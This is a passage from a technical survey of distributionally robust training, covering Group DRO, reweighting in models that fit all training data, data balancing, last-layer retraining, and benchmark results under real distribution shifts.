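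Training the adversary, a language model, directly proved unstable. Michel and colleagues therefore fit it to the training data with each example weighted by the exponential of its loss, as a Kullback-Leibler adversary in the joint ball would weight it. This makes the language model a smoothed version of that adversary. It raises the weight of the kinds of text that the classifier tends to get wrong, as far as it can learn to recognise them. A large enough language model could memorise single sentences, so the restriction to groups is less clear-cut than when the groups are named.

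They first tested this on movie reviews, after adding "so," to the start of 95 per cent of the negative reviews and 5 per cent of the positive ones. This made the word a strong but unreliable clue to the label. The four groups were the combinations of label and presence or absence of the added word. Two further tests used collections of tweets labelled for hateful or offensive language, with groups formed from the label and an automatic estimate of the writer's dialect. The table gives the percentage accuracy in the worst group, averaged over five runs.

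| Training | Reviews | 25,000 tweets | 100,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.2 | 53.2 | 19.6 |
| Joint ball | 28.1 | 54.1 | 17.5 |
| Language model as adversary | 35.0 | 69.1 | 30.3 |
| True groups known | 67.7 | 74.5 | 55.2 |

The learned adversary did better than the joint ball on all three datasets. On the smaller collection of tweets, it came close to training with the true groups without lowering average accuracy. On the reviews, average accuracy fell from 95 to 84 per cent, and accuracy in the worst group was 35 per cent, still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The joint ball also helped a great deal on the reviews, so an adversary that can reweight every example doesn't always produce the ordinary classifier in practice, particularly when one misleading clue causes most of the high losses.

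Training a language model for this purpose takes a lot of compute, and good generative models are not available for every kind of data. Michel and colleagues suggested modelling the density ratio directly, as *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022) does.

All these results also depend on when training stops. On the reviews, Michel and colleagues trained a classifier with fixed settings, saved it at regular intervals and compared rules for choosing among the saved versions. The version with the best average validation accuracy had a worst-group accuracy of zero. Their own rule finds each version's highest loss against all the adversaries saved during training, then picks the version for which that loss is lowest. The version it picked had a worst-group accuracy of 32 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the version chosen using the true groups.

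On the larger collection of tweets, using the true groups only to choose among finished models raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 20 to 34 per cent. Without any group labels, the learned adversary achieved a smaller gain.

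## Models that fit every training example

The length of training matters so much because a large neural network can usually fit every training example eventually. A misspecified model has to get some examples wrong, but an interpolating model like this one has training losses that are all close to zero, so no reweighting can raise their average much. If the four losses in the first worked example (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4) were all divided by 1,000, the Pearson weights would stay the same, because they depend only on the losses' relative sizes, but the robust loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.00076.

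A model with zero training loss minimises both the ordinary and the robust objective, as Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2014. But a large network can fit the same data in many ways, and the resulting models can differ greatly on new data. Whether robust training helps then depends on which of these models it produces.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied this with Group DRO, which solves

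$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\frac1{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i ,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. This is structural training without a limit on how far the group proportions can move, so the worst mixture always consists of the single group with the highest average loss. The developer has to know the group of every training example, but the model doesn't receive the group as an input.

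An algorithm that jumped to the worst group at every step could be unstable. Group DRO instead keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and updates it gradually. If $L_g$ is the group's current average loss and $\eta$ a step size, the update is

$$q_g\;\leftarrow\;\frac{q_g\exp(\eta L_g)}{\sum_h q_h\exp(\eta L_h)} .$$

A gradient step on the weighted loss then updates the model. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses are 0.2 and 1.2, and $\eta$ is 0.1. After one step the harder group has 52.5 per cent of the weight. After ten steps it would have 73 per cent if the losses stayed the same. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the error after $T$ steps is at most on the order of $1/\sqrt T$. A pass over the data takes less than 5 per cent longer than in ordinary training.

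They tested the method on three data sets in which a superficial clue usually gives away the label. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, and most of its waterbirds appear over water and most of its landbirds over land. Only 56 images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair, only 1,387 training images show blond men. MultiNLI has 206,175 sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a clue to contradiction, and in only 1,521 pairs does such a word appear when the second sentence follows from the first. Each combination of label and clue forms a group.

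### Perfect in training, poor on rare groups

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network, and BERT, a language model. The table gives the test accuracy in the worst group, followed by the average accuracy, in per cent.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 60.0 / 97.3 | 41.1 / 94.8 | 65.7 / 82.5 |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9 / 97.4 | 41.1 / 94.7 | 66.4 / 82.0 |
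| Ordinary, strong penalty | 21.3 / 95.7 | 37.8 / 95.8 | – |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6 / 96.6 | 86.7 / 93.5 | – |
| Ordinary, early stopping | 6.7 / 93.8 | 25.0 / 94.6 | 66.0 / 82.8 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0 / 93.2 | 88.3 / 91.8 | 77.7 / 81.4 |

With standard settings, both methods correctly classified at least 99 per cent of the training examples in every group, but on CelebA they correctly classified fewer than half of the new images in the worst group. They therefore failed to generalise. A network can memorise 56 waterbirds on land without learning to recognise waterbirds regardless of background.

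The strong penalty on large parameters was 1,000 times the usual one for CelebA and 10,000 times for Waterbirds. It prevents the model from fitting every example, so the model fits some poorly. Under ordinary training these were in the rare groups, and worst-group accuracy was only 36 per cent even on the Waterbirds training images. Group DRO reached 97.5 per cent on the same images. Without Group DRO, the penalty therefore made worst-group accuracy much lower. It helped Group DRO because the model again had to trade accuracy on one group against accuracy on another, and the group weights are meant to manage that trade-off. On MultiNLI a stronger penalty did not help, but early stopping did.

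Sagawa and colleagues conclude that Group DRO does no better than ordinary training when both fit the data perfectly. That is true of CelebA and nearly true of MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds Group DRO gained 17 percentage points with standard settings. *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026) reports almost the same pattern in a rerun. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 42.0 per cent with a weak penalty and 85.4 with a strong one, while on Waterbirds it was 76.5 and 84.2. The paper's own method, which nests one optimisation problem inside another, reached 86.1 per cent on CelebA even with the weak penalty, although its average accuracy was almost 4 points lower than Group DRO's.

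Even under a strong penalty, small groups generalise less well than large ones. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images in the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,498, so training keeps reducing the small group's loss even after its measured value has fallen below that of the large group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent, while average accuracy fell by about 3 points. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 1.1 points. The added terms would have no effect in ordinary training, because their average is a constant.

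A simpler alternative to Group DRO gives every group the same fixed total weight. With the penalty and stopping time tuned for each method, equal weighting reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0 per cent on Waterbirds and 83.3 on CelebA, compared with 91.4 and 88.9 for Group DRO and 63.7 and 47.8 for ordinary training. Most of the gain on the image data therefore came from balancing the groups rather than from adjusting the weights adversarially. On MultiNLI, however, equal weighting reached only 64.8 per cent, slightly below ordinary training, while Group DRO reached 77.7.

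### Why every reweighting reaches the same model

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) explains mathematically why weights can lose their effect. The result covers any method that repeatedly assigns weights to the training examples and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss, whether the weights stay fixed or change at every step. These methods include importance weighting, the joint-ball methods and Group DRO.

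The simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. If $q_i^{(t)}$ is the weight of example $i$ at step $t$, the update is

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_i q_i^{(t)}\big(\theta^{(t)}\!\cdot x_i-y_i\big)\,x_i .$$

Each step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters. The weights change only the multiples, so $\theta^{(t)}-\theta^{(0)}$ is always a linear combination of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the labels. Every reweighting that brings the training loss to zero therefore ends at the same model.

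Suppose the training inputs are $(1,0,1)$ with label 1 and $(0,1,1)$ with label 0, and the parameters start at zero. Training can then reach only parameters of the form $(a,b,a+b)$. Fitting both labels requires $2a+b=1$ and $a+2b=0$, which gives $(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. The parameters $(1,0,0)$ also fit both labels and would make different predictions on other inputs, but training cannot reach them however the examples are weighted. Tripling the weight of one example changes the path and speed of training, but not the final parameters.

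Zhai and colleagues showed this with a linear model of 784 parameters and six images of handwritten digits, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. They trained the model separately with ordinary training, importance weighting that gave each digit equal total weight, and Group DRO. All three training losses went to zero, and the three sets of parameters converged to the same values.

The argument assumes that the training loss reaches zero, which is guaranteed if the learning rate is small and each weight converges to a positive limit. The Group DRO weights did so in the six-image test, as expected, since the multiplicative update barely changes the weights once all the group losses are tiny. CVaR gives most examples no weight at any given moment, so it may not satisfy the condition on the weights, but it still ends at the same model if its training loss reaches zero.

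The result extends to very wide neural networks. The network's parameters move so little during training that its output is almost a linear function of them, with the gradients at the starting point as features. The span argument then applies to those gradients. At any test input of bounded size, the predictions of the reweighted and ordinary networks differ by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power −1/4. The proof requires the last layer's connection weights to start at zero, a condition Zhai and colleagues added to fix a flaw in an earlier proof.

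A penalty on the distance from the starting point breaks the equivalence in principle, but a weak one has little effect. If the training loss still falls below $\varepsilon$, the wide network's predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most the order of $\sqrt\varepsilon$. In the six-image test, all three methods reached the same solution with a penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 10, they reached different solutions, and none fitted the data perfectly. This agrees with the experiments on CelebA, where Group DRO improved only when the model could no longer fit every training image.

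### The same result for classifiers

With the logistic loss, the parameters don't converge to a finite value, because the loss keeps falling as they grow. The predicted labels depend only on the direction of the parameters. For linear models, Zhai and colleagues prove that under the same conditions on the weights, this direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose smallest margin on the training data is as large as possible for parameters of length one. The weights don't affect which classifier this is, because giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including three copies of it, and copies don't change which examples lie closest to the boundary.

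The proof for wide networks fails here because the parameters grow until the linear approximation is useless. With a penalty that keeps the parameters finite, Zhai and colleagues prove a weaker result, that a network with training loss below $\varepsilon$ agrees with a maximum-margin classifier wherever that classifier's output exceeds a threshold proportional to $1/\sqrt{\log(1/(2\varepsilon))}$. Reducing the training loss from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$ lowers this threshold by only about 30 per cent, so the theorem can fail to cover many inputs near the boundary.

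All these results assume that training continues to convergence, and the results for networks also assume that the features barely change. In practice, networks learn features, and developers stop training after a finite time. Either difference could explain why Group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds even though it fitted every training image. The theory is more convincing as an explanation of why the effect of the weights tends to fade than as a prediction for any particular network.

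### A loss that keeps the weights alive

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the fading effect of importance weights to the shape of the loss rather than the size of the model. When the margin $z$ is large, the logistic loss is nearly the exponential loss $e^{-z}$. Since $w\,e^{-z}=e^{-(z-\ln w)}$, a weight of $w$ has the same effect as subtracting $\ln w$ from the margin, and this fixed amount becomes negligible as the margins grow without limit. With a loss that falls like $1/z$, however, $w/z=1/(z/w)$, so a weight has the same effect as dividing the margin by $w$, no matter how large the margin becomes.

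They replace the tail of the loss by $1/z^a$ with $a>0$. If the data are linearly separable, gradient descent on a linear model then converges to the direction that solves

$$\min_{\|\theta\|=1}\;\sum_i\frac{w_i}{z_i^{\,a}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_i>0 ,$$

where $z_i$ is the margin of example $i$. Unlike the maximum-margin direction, this one depends on the weights.

For two examples whose inputs, multiplied by their labels, are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the maximum-margin direction gives each a margin of 0.71. With $a=1$ and a weight of 8 on the second example, the best direction is proportional to $(1,2)$, and the margins are 0.45 and 0.89. Making the second margin twice the first therefore requires a weight of $2^3$.

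The main theorem of Wang and colleagues also uses a cubed weight. It concerns two classes that form separate clusters in a space with far more dimensions than there are examples. One class has $\tau$ times as many training examples as the other, but both are equally common in the test data. The usual importance weight for the rarer class would be $\tau$. The theorem instead uses a weight of about $\tau^3$, which is 1,000 when $\tau$ is 10. With this weight, the test error goes to zero as the problem grows, if the cluster centres are far enough apart. In the same setting, if the imbalance is severe, the maximum-margin classifier largely ignores the rare class and has a test error of at least 1/8.

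They then trained networks past the point of perfect training accuracy on two tasks. One was to distinguish cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training data. The other used 2 per cent of CelebA, with 33 images in the smallest group. Weighting the examples had little effect with cross-entropy. The weighted new loss gave significantly higher test accuracy than weighted cross-entropy on both tasks, and raising the weights to a power of 1.5 or 2 increased the gain. Early stopping improved accuracy with both losses and removed much of the difference between them on CelebA. Discarding data from the larger groups was also a strong baseline for networks that fit every training example.

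### Demanding a larger margin from rare groups

Another way to keep the group information is to put it inside the loss. Lu, Izzo and colleagues (2022), in *Importance Tempering*, replace the exponential loss $e^{-z}$ by $e^{-f_g z}$, where $f_g$ is a factor chosen for group $g$, and a smaller factor demands a larger margin from the group's examples. For a broad class of networks, including standard ones with ReLU units and no bias terms, they show that training moves towards a solution of

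$$\min_\theta\|\theta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_i\ge \frac1{f_{g_i}} .$$

The solution may be only a stationary point. In the example with two points, a factor of one half for the second point means its margin must be twice that of the first. This gives the direction $(1,2)$, the same direction that a weight of 8 on that point gives with the $1/z$ loss.

When the groups are the labels, an error bound in the paper suggests making $f_g$ proportional to $\sqrt{n_g}$. A class with a hundredth as many examples as another then gets ten times the margin. On CIFAR-10, with half the classes reduced to a hundredth of their size, worst-class accuracy was 21.5 per cent with ordinary training, 33.2 with weighting and 57.2 with tempering.

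Group sizes alone do not determine the best factor when a misleading clue is the problem, so Lu and colleagues tune it by hand. Tempering came close to the published Group DRO scores, with 90.1 per cent against 88.9 on CelebA, 89.5 against 91.4 on Waterbirds, and 75.9 against 77.7 on MultiNLI. It also made better use of wider networks, since on CelebA weighting peaked at width 20, with 85.0 per cent, and tempering at width 100, with 86.7. But the researchers stopped training early and selected each of these models by its worst-group validation accuracy, so the width test is weaker evidence about models trained to convergence.

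In *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime*, Lai and Muthukumar (2024) analyze the trade-off in giving a rare group larger margins in linear models. Their data contain a genuine feature and a misleading one that agrees with the label in the majority group but not in the minority. They multiply each group's labels by a factor, then fit the results exactly with the smallest possible parameters. This changes the targets rather than the weights on the losses, so it can change the solution even when the model fits every training example. Under their assumptions, a classifier with group-specific margins has the same solution.

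If the two features are equally strong, the error in group $g$ is of the order of

$$\exp\!\left(-c\,\frac{m_g R^2}{d}\right),$$

where $R$ measures the total strength of the features, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $c$ is a constant. The quantity $m_g$ acts like an effective number of examples. Without adjustment it is $n_g^2/n$. If the factors are inversely proportional to group size, it is the product of the two group sizes divided by $n$, for both groups. With 190 majority and 10 minority examples, the adjustment changes the effective numbers from 180.5 and 0.5 to 9.5 for each.

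The rare group gains, but the common group loses most of its advantage. Upper and lower bounds of the same form rule out a better rate for this family of methods. A ridge penalty, which shrinks the parameters, changes only the constant, although it reduced the worst group's error somewhat in simulations. In the same simulations, the common group became the worst group once the rare group's factor exceeded the value that equalises the effective numbers.

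### Throwing data away

Developers can also make the groups equal in size before training. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) randomly discarded examples until every group was as small as the smallest. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 3.4 per cent of those in CelebA. They also tried keeping all the data but drawing examples from each group equally often. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and picked the model with the best worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

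| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Equal sampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Discarding | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Ordinary training did far better here than the 60.0 and 41.1 per cent that Sagawa and colleagues reported for Waterbirds and CelebA with standard settings. Careful tuning and model selection with group labels explain much of the apparent advantage of robust training. On three of the four data sets, the two balancing methods and Group DRO were statistically indistinguishable.

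The exception is MultiNLI, where Group DRO was more than 8 points ahead. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation words appear in too few sentence pairs to dominate what the model learns, so removing the clue completely does more harm than good. Discarding also leaves only about 9,000 of the 206,175 pairs.

Discarding also depends less on regularisation. When the researchers considered only models with a weak penalty and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy over the four data sets fell by 10.3 points for Group DRO and 12 for equal sampling, but only 1.5 for discarding. The theory of interpolating models explains this well, because deleting examples can change which ones lie closest to the boundary, while weighting them does not. Stopping equal sampling early has a similar effect to discarding, because the model has by then seen the rare examples repeatedly and many of the common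 ones not at all. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding lowers a maximum-margin classifier's worst-group error when the data have heavy tails.

Group labels remained important for choosing the model. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead of using group labels, the average worst-group accuracy of Group DRO fell from 80.5 to about 66 per cent, and that of discarding examples fell from 78.8 to about 68 per cent. Discarding examples was faster, taking a median of 5 minutes per pass over the data compared with 39 for Group DRO.

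### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) suggests that networks trained in the ordinary way often learn the right features but use them badly. One such network, trained on Waterbirds, had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8 per cent, but 93.7 per cent when the same kinds of birds appeared on a plain grey background. Another network, trained without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, reached only 38.4 per cent on the usual test images but 94 per cent on the grey background.

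Deep feature reweighting takes a network trained in the ordinary way and replaces its last layer with a logistic regression, fitted on a small set of held-out data with groups of equal size. Its worst-group accuracy, with Group DRO's from the same comparison in parentheses, was 92.9 per cent (91.4) on Waterbirds, 88.3 (88.9) on CelebA, 74.7 (77.7) on MultiNLI and 70.1 (69.9) on CivilComments. Retraining the last layer needs no group labels for the main training set and takes minutes even on a data set of over a million images.

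The comparison somewhat favours the method, because it trains on validation data that Group DRO uses only for tuning. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that the Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that a developer who has such data should use it to improve the model. They also found that retraining on the original training data worked less well, as one would expect if the features already separate those examples almost perfectly.

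Retraining the last layer can't recover information lost in earlier layers. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard key attributes there. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers and significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. In the 2025 study of last-layer retraining, success with a small vision transformer, Swin-Tiny, also depended on whether the researchers balanced the data by discarding, repeating or reweighting examples.

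### Where these methods stand now

Group DRO is still competitive with other methods. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that Group DRO generally corrected biased models more strongly than last-layer retraining, but took longer to converge. It did not always correct them fully. On one artificial data set, the model misclassified nearly all minority examples before the correction and about half afterwards, and its accuracy on the majority fell. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) treats the version with early stopping as the most competitive variant of Group DRO.

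Recent gains on the old benchmarks are often small. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) learns the groups during training and raises Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 86.0 to 87.8 per cent, still below what last-layer retraining achieved in 2022. Newer methods also incorporate the simple ones. *ProME* (2026), which needs no group labels for the training data, freezes each candidate network and fits a group-balanced logistic regression on top before comparing the candidates.

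A high score on these benchmarks shows mainly that a model can handle new proportions of known groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the minority group of Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped notably. Group DRO offers no guarantee against such a change within a group. The paper's method lets the adversary change the contents of the groups as well as their proportions, and its worst-group accuracy stayed high.

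## Tests on data whose distribution really changed

In tests of Group DRO on Waterbirds and similar benchmarks, the developer specifies in advance which groups may become more or less common. When a classifier is used in another country or another year, nobody has specified the shift, and the inputs, the labels and the relation between them may all change at once. Robust training did well in a few experiments on such shifts, but it does much less well on large benchmarks.

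### Typed digits among handwritten ones

The clearest success comes from Duchi and Namkoong. They replaced up to 10 per cent of MNIST's 60,000 handwritten training digits with typed digits in various fonts, trained classifiers on the mixture, and tested them on typed digits alone. The training data did not mark which images were typed. The classifiers were linear models on 4,509 features from a small neural network. The limit on the size of their parameters was the one that worked best for ordinary training in cross-validation.

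The table compares ordinary training with robust training over a Pearson ball of radius 100 (50 in the paper's convention). Each cell gives the percentage error rate on typed digits, first for ordinary and then for robust training.

| Typed share of training data | All typed digits | Digit 9 | Digit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.4 / 16.8 | 30.1 / 26.0 | 35.6 / 38.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.1 / 10.4 | 22.0 / 17.0 | 21.1 / 14.3 |
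| 1% | 6.0 / 5.2 | 10.7 / 5.8 | 8.0 / 8.0 |
| 1.67% | 5.1 / 3.8 | 9.4 / 4.1 | 6.6 / 5.9 |
| 10% | 2.1 / 0.6 | 3.4 / 0.6 | 1.8 / 0.4 |

Robust training lowered the overall error at every share of typed digits and reduced accuracy on handwritten digits by at most 0.2 points. Shrunken scores cannot explain the gain, because it was measured in the error rate itself. The gain also doesn't contradict Theorem 2, because a linear model with bounded parameters cannot give every image its own best score.

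A Pearson ball of radius 100 contains every group that makes up at least 1/101 of the data, or about 1 per cent. When the training set had no typed digits, reweighting could not produce any, and robust training removed only 3 per cent of the errors. When typed digits made up 10 per cent of the training set, it removed 71 per cent. At a share of 0.1 per cent, the typed digits as a group lie far outside the ball, but robust training still removed 14 per cent of the errors. An adversary can evidently help a group somewhat even when it cannot reach the group's exact distribution.

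Adding data helped more than changing the training objective. Adding 60 typed images, six per digit, cut the error of ordinary training from 17.4 to 12.1 per cent, about nine times the gain from robust training without them. Duchi and Namkoong say that the effects are not always strong, and suspect the reason is that typed digits differ from the worst case the method optimizes for.

### Hard breeds and large errors

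In their other two experiments on real data, the distribution did not change. One used Stanford Dogs, a set of 20,580 photographs with 100 training images for each of 120 breeds. They trained one binary classifier per breed, ranked the breeds by score, and counted a photograph as correct if the right breed was among the top five. With robust training, overall accuracy rose from 28 to 38 per cent, and accuracy on each model's worst breed rose from 3 to 17 per cent.

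The rise in overall accuracy is surprising, because robust training is expected to reduce average performance. Duchi and Namkoong conjecture that robust training acted as regularisation. It may also have helped by rebalancing the labels, since only one training image in 120 is a positive example for any given breed, and an adversary that puts more weight on hard examples will tend to put more weight on these. The theorems about predicted labels mostly don't apply here, because the top five breeds depend on how the scores of 120 classifiers compare, not on the sign of any one score.

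The other experiment tested predictions of violent crime rates in 2,118 communities from 122 attributes, with absolute error as both training and test loss. Over 50 random splits, the robust model's largest error was much smaller than that of regression with the usual penalties on large parameters, and its median error was the same or slightly higher, as expected of robust regression.

Duchi and Namkoong changed the relation between inputs and labels in a simulation. They trained linear classifiers on 100 points with 10 per cent wrong labels, then tested them after rotating the true boundary in a random direction. Robust training gave a higher average hinge loss than ordinary training without rotation and a lower one under large rotations. The training data don't indicate the direction of rotation, so after a quarter turn any method will be wrong half the time on average. A model can lower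 its hinge loss on such data just by shrinking its scores, so the simulation shows robustness in the loss but not whether robust training reduced errors.

### Images and text from new places

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark built from seven image collections. Each collection contains several domains, such as photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object, and classifiers are tested on a domain that was absent from training. Every method had the same budget for random search over its settings. With settings selected on held-out data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 66.6 per cent accuracy, and Group DRO, with the training domains as groups, averaged 64.8 per cent.

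*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collects datasets with distribution shifts that arise in applications. In classifying toxic comments, group DRO raised accuracy for the worst-classified demographic group from 56 to 70 per cent, but those groups were also present in the training data. On tissue images from a new hospital and wildlife photographs from new camera sites, group DRO did no better than ordinary training.

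Namkoong similarly concludes, in the lecture slides *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, that changes to the training algorithm have not made image classifiers robust, whereas larger training sets have. Namkoong also helped to develop the theory of robust training, and so is not a hostile critic of it.

### Fifteen tasks with tables of records

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compares 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks that use tables of data such as survey answers and hospital records. The test population differs from the training population in, for example, region, school or type of health insurance, and the developer is assumed to know nothing about it in advance. The accuracy of well-tuned tree-based models fell by anywhere from 1.3 points, for predicting income in a new region,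 to 34.5 points, for predicting whether pupils at new schools will answer their next question correctly.

The robust methods were CVaR, a Pearson ball and Group DRO, all used to train standard neural networks. No method consistently beat the baselines. Some robust methods had a smaller gap between training-population and test-population accuracy, but they also had lower accuracy on the training population. A smaller gap is no advantage in itself, because a model that falls from 78 to 74 per cent is no more accurate on the new population than one that falls from 84 to 74.

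Across tasks and methods, accuracy on the training population and accuracy on the test population had a correlation of 0.81. A model's accuracy on the training population, combined with the change in label frequencies, explained 99 per cent of the variation in its accuracy on the test population. Much of that variation is probably between tasks, so the figure doesn't exclude small differences between methods, but it makes a large benefit from any one method unlikely.

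Gardner and colleagues also tested the remedy that Hu and colleagues proposed for label shift, using Group DRO with the class labels as groups. Accuracy fell more on tasks where label frequencies changed more, and neither Group DRO nor another method designed for label shift removed this pattern. They note that in nearly all real cases, the labels, the inputs and the relation between them change in some unknown mixture. A method that guards against one of these changes can therefore still fail because of the others.

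### Separating the two kinds of shift

To find out which change did the damage, one has to split the loss of accuracy into parts. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this by comparing the two populations on inputs that both contain. Let $R_p(x)$ and $R_q(x)$ be a model's expected loss at input $x$ under the training and test relation between inputs and labels. Let $s$ be a shared input distribution, proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, which gives little weight to inputs that are rare in either population. Then

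$$\mathbb{E}_q[R_q]-\mathbb{E}_p[R_p]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s[R_p]-\mathbb{E}_p[R_p]}_{\text{inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s[R_q]-\mathbb{E}_s[R_p]}_{\text{conditional}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R_q]-\mathbb{E}_s[R_q]}_{\text{inputs}} .$$

Suppose 80 per cent of the training population is young and 80 per cent of the test population is old. The model's error rate for young people is 10 per cent in both populations, but its error rate for old people is 30 per cent in training and 40 per cent in the test. Its total error rises from 14 to 34 per cent. The shared distribution is half young and half old. Moving from the training ages to the shared ages adds 6 points, the higher error rate for old people adds 5, and moving from the shared ages to the test ages adds 9. A quarter of the increase therefore comes from the conditional shift and the rest from the change in ages.

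Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this method to census and traffic data. They examined 169 pairs of source and target populations, mostly different states, where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In at least 80 per cent of the pairs, the conditional shift caused most of the fall. They suspect that the tables lack variables that matter for the outcome and differ between places. Conditional shifts are less common in image data, because an image usually contains most of what is needed to label it.

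They then compared 22 methods on seven selected shifts. The methods included Group DRO, as well as CVaR and Pearson balls with and without DORO's removal of outliers. For each method and shift, they tried 200 configurations and chose the one that did best on held-out source data. The table shows how much accuracy XGBoost, a tree-based model, lost, how much of that loss came from the conditional shift, and how the robust methods compared with the others on the target data.

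| Prediction task and shift | Accuracy lost, points | Conditional share | Robust methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | competitive |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | weaker |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | weaker |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | weaker |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | competitive |
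| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | weaker |
| Long taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | competitive |

Robust training did comparatively well both on the shift with no conditional part and on the shift that was entirely conditional, so the type of shift does not predict when it works. However, there are only seven cases, and the comparison is not entirely even. The robust methods trained neural networks, while the balancing and fairness methods used XGBoost, which is usually stronger on tabular data. The 200 configurations for each robust method also had to cover both the radius and all the network's settings.

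Several of these shifts lacked the strong link between training and test accuracy that Gardner and colleagues found. For income in Puerto Rico, accuracy in California explained only 19 per cent of the variation in target accuracy, compared with 84 per cent for the shift in age. When the relation between inputs and labels changes, accuracy on the training distribution is a poor guide to accuracy on other distributions, which also makes it hard to tune a robust method with data from the training distribution.

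### The adversary's population and the real one

The shift in age shows how large a ball has to be to contain a real change. Four fifths of the source data are from the younger group, and the target reverses the proportions. Younger people thus have a density ratio of 0.25 and older people a ratio of 4, which gives a Pearson divergence of

$$0.8\times(0.25-1)^2+0.2\times(4-1)^2=2.25,$$

even if the two groups stay the same internally. A ball of radius 0.5, as in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, does not contain this shift. A ball of radius 2.25 does, but its adversary can also raise an error rate of 20 per cent to 80 per cent. The real shift cost XGBoost 11 points. A model trained against the whole ball therefore prepares mainly for populations far worse than the one it will meet.

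Namkoong's slides report the same mismatch in census data, from an analysis of about 10,000 robust models that differed in model type, the distance that defines the uncertainty set, the radius and the rule for choosing settings. Model type mattered most, and trees performed much better than other types. The effect of the choice of uncertainty set varied with the outcome being predicted, and robust training was unreliable even when judged by accuracy in the state where accuracy was lowest.

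Training against a Kullback-Leibler ball improved accuracy in the worst of 50 target states on the health insurance task. To examine the adversary's reweighting, the researchers trained tree-based models directly on the reweighted data. Accuracy in the worst state improved again, but accuracy over all the target states fell a lot. The reweighted data had something in common with one difficult state but little with most of the others.

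A narrower adversary might better match the real change. Namkoong describes tests in which the adversary could alter only a few columns, such as those that differ most between age groups. The results depended heavily on which columns were chosen, so the difficulty shifts from choosing a radius to choosing variables.

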